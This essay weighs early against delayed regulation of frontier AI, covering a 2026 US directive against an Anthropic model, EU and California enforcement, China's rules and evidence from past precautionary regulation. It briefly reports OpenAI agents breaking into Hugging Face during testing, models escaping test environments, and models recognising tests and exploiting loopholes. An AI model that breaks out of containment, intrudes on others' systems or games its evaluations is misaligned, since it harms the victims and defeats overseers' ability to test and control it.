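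Anthropic had a commercial interest in that result. But the claim is specific enough for others to check, and Commerce published no evidence against it. If the claim is right, the directive removed very little danger, because an attacker could have used another model the same day.

The directive produced a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks more of the harmless requests made during ordinary programming. The government gained a promise of earlier access to Anthropic's models. Customers lost about two and a half weeks of use, and the companies defending their networks with Mythos lost at least two weeks. Some European politicians took the episode as a reason to depend less on American AI.

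The order had a larger effect on OpenAI. On 26 June the company limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it could not launch the model broadly until it received approval on 8 July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the threat of similar treatment had made the voluntary testing program voluntary in name only. The center is a left-leaning advocacy group critical of the president, but events support its argument. Within a month of an executive order that disclaimed mandatory licensing, the two leading developers were negotiating with officials over who could use their models.

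The directive could not have prevented the most serious known incident of the following month. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face in July was still in testing, so it had no foreign customers for the order to affect. At most, the order could have kept foreign employees away from the weights, including researchers who might have been needed to fix the problem. Ted Lieu, one of the four who had written to Lutnick, responded to the break-in by introducing a bill to give the government power to shut down AI models, as DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports.

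### Speed, favoritism and reversal

Critics of the directive worry that officials who act without a specific statute follow weaker procedures, can favor their friends, and can reverse their decisions later. Weaker procedures may be necessary in an emergency, when a careful hearing could take too long, but an emergency order can still come with a quick review.

Suppose a reported flaw has a 10% chance of being serious, officials need two days to find out whether it is, and a shutdown for a serious flaw lasts 18 days. Let *c* be the loss from each day without the model, and *h* the harm done each day if the flaw is serious and the model stays available.

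| Policy | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Stop the model for 18 days whatever the flaw turns out to be | 18*c* |
| Check first, and stop the model only if the flaw is serious | 0.2*h* + 1.8*c* |
| Stop the model, check, and restore it if the flaw is minor | 3.6*c* |

Stopping the model and then checking is always better than a fixed shutdown, and it is better than checking first if *h* is more than nine times *c*. So a sudden order can be right even when the alarm is probably false, if someone promptly reviews the order against a known standard. Lutnick's letter contained no such standard. Anthropic said on the first evening that other public models had the same ability, and Fable stayed off for another 18 days. A real investigation may take more than two days, but it would still need criteria for ending the shutdown.

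The evidence of favoritism is mixed. Rozenshtein notes that officials reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other companies' models with comparable hacking skills. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic, and the supply chain ruling in August makes a vindictive motive easier to believe. But OpenAI, which had a better relationship with the administration, also had to hold back a model for 12 days. OpenAI got to negotiate before its launch, while Anthropic lost a product that people were already using. Without published criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether the risks justified that difference in treatment.

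The best-documented weakness of relying on existing powers is that a later president can reverse how they are used. Biden's order required reporting to begin within 90 days, far faster than any frontier statute has taken effect, but Trump revoked it less than 15 months after it was signed. The government therefore stopped collecting these reports more than a year before Mythos, when a longer record would have been useful.

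Export rules have been unstable too. In January 2025 the Biden administration put the weights of some of the most advanced models on the control list. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not formally repeal most of it until November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). For 18 months, companies had to plan around a rule that was still law but that the government did not intend to enforce. The new rule took effect the day it was published, with public comments to follow.

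Defenders of slow legislation can fairly claim that easy reversal is also a benefit. Commerce ended the Fable order in 18 days, while Congress left the wording of its hacking law uncorrected for 35 years. But they usually object to government control over which models companies may release, and the lack of a statute did not prevent such control in 2026. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) observed in July that oversight was increasingly happening through existing laws and informal coordination. A statutory power need not be slower to use. Congress would have to create a suspension power like the one in the FRONTIER Act in advance, but officials could then act as quickly as Lutnick did.

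### Britain's regulators and China's measures

Britain has chosen to rely on existing regulators. A government white paper in March 2023 gave them five principles to apply, such as safety and fairness, and created neither a new regulator nor a new legal duty. An early test was My AI, a chatbot that Snap gave all its British users in April 2023. In October, the data protection regulator warned that Snap might not have properly assessed the risks to children's privacy. Snap produced a fuller assessment, and the regulator closed the case in May 2024.

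That is a respectable result for an ordinary consumer product, and it took no new statute. Britain is much weaker on dangers from the model itself. Its AI Security Institute has some of the best government testers in the world, and it helped test Fable's safeguards before launch. But it depends on developers' cooperation and cannot order them to hand over a model or delay a release. The government promised in July 2024 to impose binding duties on the developers of the most powerful models, but Parliament has still not passed a law to do so.

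China's internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI on 11 April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT appeared. The final version took effect 18 weeks later, on 15 August, compared with 12 months for SB 53. The regulator could issue the rules itself because existing laws on cybersecurity, data and privacy gave it broad powers.

Officials moved quickly but still corrected parts of the draft. It would have required chatbots' output to be true and accurate, which no developer could guarantee. After companies and academics objected, officials changed the final text to call for effective measures to improve accuracy. They also dropped a three-month deadline for retraining a model that had produced forbidden content. This is evidence against the idea that only a slow legislature can catch a bad rule.

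But the rules serve the Chinese state's priorities as well as public safety. Providers must uphold "core socialist values," and services able to influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register before launch. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. Citizens and courts have little power to resist a rule aimed at political speech, so a democracy could not copy the speed without giving up checks it has good reasons to keep.

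Even these measures don't cover models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China. The draft had covered research and development, but the regulator removed that provision. California's SB 53 is stricter on this point because it requires regular summaries of risks from internal use.

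## What evidence could settle the question

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for lawmakers who want evidence before they act on frontier AI. AI systems are improving quickly, but evidence about their risks appears slowly and is hard to interpret. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report makes no policy recommendations, so it does not favor either acting early or waiting.

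The problem resembles Collingridge's, except that he expected people to learn a technology's effects eventually. Bengio and colleagues give a reason to doubt this for AI. Models increasingly recognize when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a developer may release a model without noticing a dangerous ability. Waiting another year would produce more test results, but they might be less reliable.

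In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models without waiting for proof that they were needed, because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. If later tests are reassuring, a company can remove a safeguard more easily than a legislature can repeal a statute, which is why people disagree about how much evidence a legislature should have before passing one.

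### How much proof to demand

Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024) that evidence of a risk should meet a high standard before lawmakers adopt "highly committal" policy. This is close to the option-value argument that lawmakers need more certainty when a mistake would be hard to undo.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that demanding too much evidence can prevent anyone from gathering it. Developers hold much of the relevant information and choose what to publish. When Microsoft launched Bing Chat in February 2023, the chatbot sometimes threatened users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. If lawmakers want published evidence of danger before requiring disclosure, a company can avoid regulation by publishing nothing.

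Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence on AI with the tobacco industry's long campaign to delay regulation. They point out that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had industry ties that it did not list. The article should have disclosed those ties, but they don't make its argument wrong. The tobacco comparison is also limited, because tobacco companies had privately confirmed the harm they publicly doubted, while nobody has shown that AI developers are hiding similar proof of a coming catastrophe.

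The two groups agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Bommasani and his co-authors also called for incident reporting and monitoring, though Casper and colleagues complain that Bommasani's group gave regulators no particular role in either. Bommasani was later a lead writer of the California report that Newsom commissioned, which recommended disclosure requirements. Much of the remaining disagreement is about which laws are "highly committal."

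### Laws that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, while a required nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they think it is a reason not to postpone process regulation, because the less lawmakers know, the more they need the information that such regulation produces.

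One paper lists 15 goals for frontier AI laws. The laws could require developers to register frontier models with the government, commission independent risk assessments, document their security measures, report serious incidents and state whether they have a procedure for shutting a model down. Courts could compare a developer's documents with those of its competitors. By the paper's count in February 2025, the EU fully met nine goals and partly met five. The United States fully met only one, by having a government AI institute.

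In California, SB 53 has since met several of the goals. According to the California Legislature's analysis, the bill only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, and sets no particular standards for what they disclose. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a summary of points on which AI researchers agree, also supports reporting requirements that generate evidence.

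The distinction is useful, but it doesn't reliably separate light rules from heavy ones. Requiring an outside assessment is process regulation, yet it could delay a product as much as a license would if the developer had to wait for the result before release. SB 1047's shutdown requirement arguably concerned how developers work, and critics still thought it infeasible. Lawmakers would do better to ask how burdensome a rule is and how easily they could repeal it.

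Casper and colleagues answer the complaint that their goals are too burdensome by noting that the leading developers have already promised to do much of this work. That is less reassuring for a small developer that promised nothing. They also argue that reporting will lead to stricter laws, as some fear, only if the information persuades lawmakers. Persuasive information would be a good reason for a stricter law, but a new agency may also want more power whatever the reports contain.

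### The California report's case for acting early

Chayes and colleagues argued that lawmakers should count simulations, expert analysis and historical comparisons as evidence, as well as harms that have already happened. For example, people can predict the damage from a nuclear weapon without watching one explode. They also warned that the opportunity to shape a technology can pass, and used the internet as an example.

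Researchers knew by the 1970s that computer systems were insecure. A 1976 article documented 339 computer-related crimes from 1974, with an average loss of $544,000. In 1988 a graduate student released a program to count the machines on the internet and lost control of it, and within a day it had compromised 5 to 10% of them. The internet's designers had written its early protocols for a small community of people who trusted one another. By the time the internet became a commercial network, those choices were very hard to reverse.

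This history shows how a technology can lock in a flaw, but not that an early statute would have prevented it. Congress would have had to know in 1976 which security measures to require, and a bad choice might have lasted just as long.

The report's account of tobacco also has two sides, since both the delay in regulating and the weakness of the first federal law did harm. Robust evidence linking smoking to lung cancer appeared in the 1950s, but the first federal rule, in 1966, required only a one-line warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health." Companies had lobbied for that wording over stronger warnings. Weak federal regulation then preempted tougher state measures.

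Chayes and colleagues were more confident about transparency. Senator Scott Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that SB 53's new disclosure rules drew on their recommendations. California is therefore testing whether an early disclosure law produces useful evidence.

### Predictions that could fail

Each side can explain almost any outcome after the fact. It would help if both committed now to predictions that later evidence could contradict.

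| Measure | Defenders of delay expect | Critics of delay expect |
|---|---|---|
| Provisions obsolete within three years | Many, especially detailed rules | Few among reporting duties and broad standards |
| Time from discovering a fault to correcting it | Many years once a law is in force | A year or two |
| Entry and exit of AI developers | Fewer new companies after a law takes effect | Little change if small companies are exempt |
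| Incidents a rejected bill would have exposed or prevented | Very few | Several, some of them serious |
| Bills passed after a delay | Better protection for the same cost | Weaker protection, or no bill at all |

Researchers would need to define obsolescence before counting obsolete provisions. A provision could count as obsolete if it no longer covers what its drafters intended. For SB 53, the three years end in September 2028. A simple percentage could still mislead. If one provision in 20 is obsolete, the rate is only 5%, but an obsolete compute threshold would weaken most of the other provisions. The threshold already does not cover some leading models.

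The time a correction takes is easier to measure, and a test is under way in California. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Wiener told Pho that the narrower law had been a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked the state to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). If legislators pass an amendment in 2027 that takes effect the following January, the correction will have taken about 18 months, which would count against the fear of lock-in. If the gap remains in 2030, even though the law's sponsor and a company it regulates both wanted a stronger law, that would be a strong example for defenders of delay.

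Entry and exit are harder to study because there are few frontier developers. Researchers studying the GDPR could follow thousands of websites and millions of apps, but one merger could noticeably change the number of frontier companies. Investment in smaller developers would provide more data, though it also depends on interest rates and investors' enthusiasm for AI.

Showing that a rejected bill would have exposed an incident requires finding one that the company would otherwise have kept quiet. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in itself, so SB 1047 might have produced a faster or fuller report but would not have revealed the event. The best evidence would be incidents that come to light years later through lawsuits or government demands. It is harder still to prove that a bill would have prevented an incident, because the bill must have required a precaution that the developer skipped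 and that could have stopped the incident.

People also tend to call a later bill better if they prefer its approach. They could agree beforehand to judge bills by how many known incidents each covers and how much each costs companies. SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face break-in, but it probably costs less than SB 1047 would have. They would also have to allow for bargaining, because Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that legislators weakened SB 53 after the technology industry lobbied them.

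### Comparing states and continents

Comparing American states that have frontier AI laws with those that don't would reveal very little about safety, because developers sell the same models in all of them. The three states with such laws also regulate in much the same way, as AEI's comparison shows.

Comparing the EU with the United States cannot isolate the effect of legislation, because the two differ in too many other ways. Europe had far fewer frontier developers than the United States before the AI Act, so the Act cannot explain most of the gap today. The Act also applies to American companies that sell models in Europe. If a company improves its testing to comply, it will probably use the same tests for American customers, and the improvement will not appear as a difference between the two.

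The delay between a product's American and European releases is a better measure of what customers lose under European rules. Researchers would still have to work out which rule caused the delay. When Apple held back several AI features from Europe in 2024, for example, it blamed the EU's competition law for digital platforms.

Incident counts are also hard to interpret because a reporting law changes how many incidents become public. Suppose companies have 20 serious incidents a year without a law and disclose a quarter of them, so the public hears of five. If a law halves the number of incidents to ten and raises the disclosure rate to 80%, the public hears of eight. The recorded number rises by 60% even though fewer incidents occurred.

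Studying each company over time would avoid some of these difficulties. California, New York and the EU impose their duties on different dates, so a researcher could check whether a developer changed its testing or security when each law took effect. The EU's duties began in August 2025 and California's in January 2026, and both companies' models still broke into other organizations' computers in 2026. The laws therefore did not prevent every serious incident, but these cases can't establish how many there would have been without them. The Commission also could not yet enforce its rules when the break-ins happened.

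### What the new laws have produced

SB 53 has led companies to publish safety frameworks, but the public still knows almost nothing about the incident reports submitted under the law. Companies send these reports confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), along with summaries of the risks from using their models internally, as Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* explains. The law exempts both from public-records requests, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack.

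The California Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature its first annual report on incidents by 1 January 2027, according to its *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. A low number of incidents would be hard to interpret. Companies may have had few serious incidents, or many that fell outside the law's narrow definition, as the Hugging Face break-in did. Some confidentiality is sensible, because a detailed account of a security failure could help the next attacker. But reports that only officials can read won't settle a public argument. California could let independent researchers study them under a promise of secrecy.

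New York's RAISE Act takes effect on the day that report is due, so it has not yet required any filings.

The EU has done more with its new powers, which began on 2 August 2026. By early October its AI Office had sent requests for information to developers of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the questions covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models, as Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. One question was whether developers test models in environments the models cannot break out of. OpenAI and Anthropic had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient. If the companies' new answers are fuller, that will be small but direct evidence that a legal power can get officials more information than voluntary cooperation does.

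The European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report described by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies, and nobody has paid a fine.

The investigations would also test how well the Act's drafters anticipated the danger. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. The Act exempts research, and both companies were testing their models when the break-ins happened. Officials could argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research, but some lawyers doubt that the Act reaches that far. If the lawyers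 are right, Europe's much longer statute has a gap similar to California's, and defenders of delay can fairly count the Act as an early law that missed an important danger. It would then matter just as much how quickly the EU closed the gap.

### Alleged false alarms

Frontier AI laws are too new to show how often early regulation turns out to be unnecessary, but health and environmental rules have a longer history. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases in which critics claimed that governments had overreacted (first published as Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*). They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the suspected risk did not exist.

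| Finding | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence was still unsettled | 32 |
| Regulators had not acted | 11 |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk could create another | 6 |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 |

The four false alarms were a 1976 swine flu vaccination campaign, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, American reluctance to allow food irradiation, and a 1971 decision to plant extra corn because officials expected a crop disease to return. Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms is "misplaced."

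The study's evidence discredits many of the critics' examples but is too weak to support its broad conclusion. Only 5% of the 88 cases were genuine false alarms, but the share rises to one in eight among the 32 cases classed as either a real risk or a false alarm. If all the unsettled cases proved harmless, it would be 41% (36 of 88).

Most of the 88 cases came from four critical books and articles, so they are not a representative sample of regulations either. The results show how often those critics were right by this definition. To learn how often precautionary rules are unnecessary, researchers would have to start with a complete list of such rules, including ones nobody complained about.

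The definition also leaves out some harmful mistakes. Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, appears among the unregulated alarms. Its maker withdrew it in 1983 because of lawsuits, and later research found no good evidence that it caused birth defects. Pregnant women lost a useful drug even though no regulator had banned it. The definition would also exclude a rule that did more harm than good if the risk it addressed was real. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently.

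The question would probably remain unsettled for most frontier AI rules. Ruling out that an unreleased model could have contributed to a catastrophe is much harder than testing whether a sweetener causes cancer in people.

### When caution did harm

The swine flu campaign shows how acting early can injure people. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at a New Jersey base fell ill, and one died, from a strain resembling the flu that had killed at least 40 million people in 1918 and 1919. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country, and Congress approved $135 million with little debate. About 40 million people were vaccinated against an epidemic that never came. When officials suspended the campaign that December, they had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease that was more common among vaccinated people, and six of those patients had died.

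One government adviser had suggested producing the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. Others worried that distributing it would then take too long, but the advisory committee never properly discussed the idea. Storing the vaccine would have kept the option of vaccinating everyone without exposing millions of people to an unnecessary risk. A legislature can similarly give officials an emergency power before they need it.

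Hansen and Tickner think the campaign was reasonable given what officials knew. They may be right, since a bad result doesn't prove that a decision was bad.

Germany's nuclear phase-out is a better example of harmful regulation. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the government shut down eight reactors and passed a law to close the rest. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2022) that the closures cost society €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly because coal plants replaced some of the lost power and their pollution killed people. Nuclear accidents are a real danger, so this wouldn't count as a false alarm, but the phase-out probably did more harm than it prevented.

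The closest parallel to approving AI models before release is drug approval. In 1962 Congress began requiring companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. The economists Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas later compared the United States with Britain, which did not yet have this requirement. During the 1960s the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. Something other than the American law caused much of the decline, but the law may explain part of the difference between the two countries. The comparison was possible because each country approved drugs separately. It measures the drop in new drugs but not the benefit to patients of no longer taking drugs that did nothing.

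These cases are reasons for caution about rules that stop people from using a technology, but they give little reason to oppose a law that makes a developer report a break-in.

### What data cannot decide

Even decades of good records might not show whether a law reduces the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened. Suppose the risk is 1% a year without the law, and the law either halves it or does nothing. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is then 95% if the law works and 90% if it doesn't. After ten such years, someone who started out 50% confident that the law works would be only 51% confident. After a hundred, they would be 62% confident.

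Casper and colleagues cite the space shuttle Challenger, which completed nine flights before it broke apart on its tenth in 1986. The earlier successes had encouraged engineers to neglect warnings. Near misses can provide more information than successes because they happen more often. But break-ins to computers by AI agents are weak evidence of whether another model could help someone start an epidemic. Predicting one from the other requires a theory of how the two dangers are related.

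Better evidence would also leave people disagreeing about values. A licensing law that cut the yearly chance of a catastrophe killing ten million people by a tenth of a percentage point would save an average of 10,000 lives a year. If it also delayed medical discoveries that would have saved 8,000, someone who counts only expected deaths would support it. The same person would oppose it if the reduction in risk were half as large, and that difference is unlikely to show up in any data.

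Other people would reject that way of counting. Some would accept the deaths of more than 10,000 patients a year to avoid a disaster from which society might never recover. Others would say that preventing a catastrophe that may never happen doesn't justify letting people die of diseases AI could help cure.
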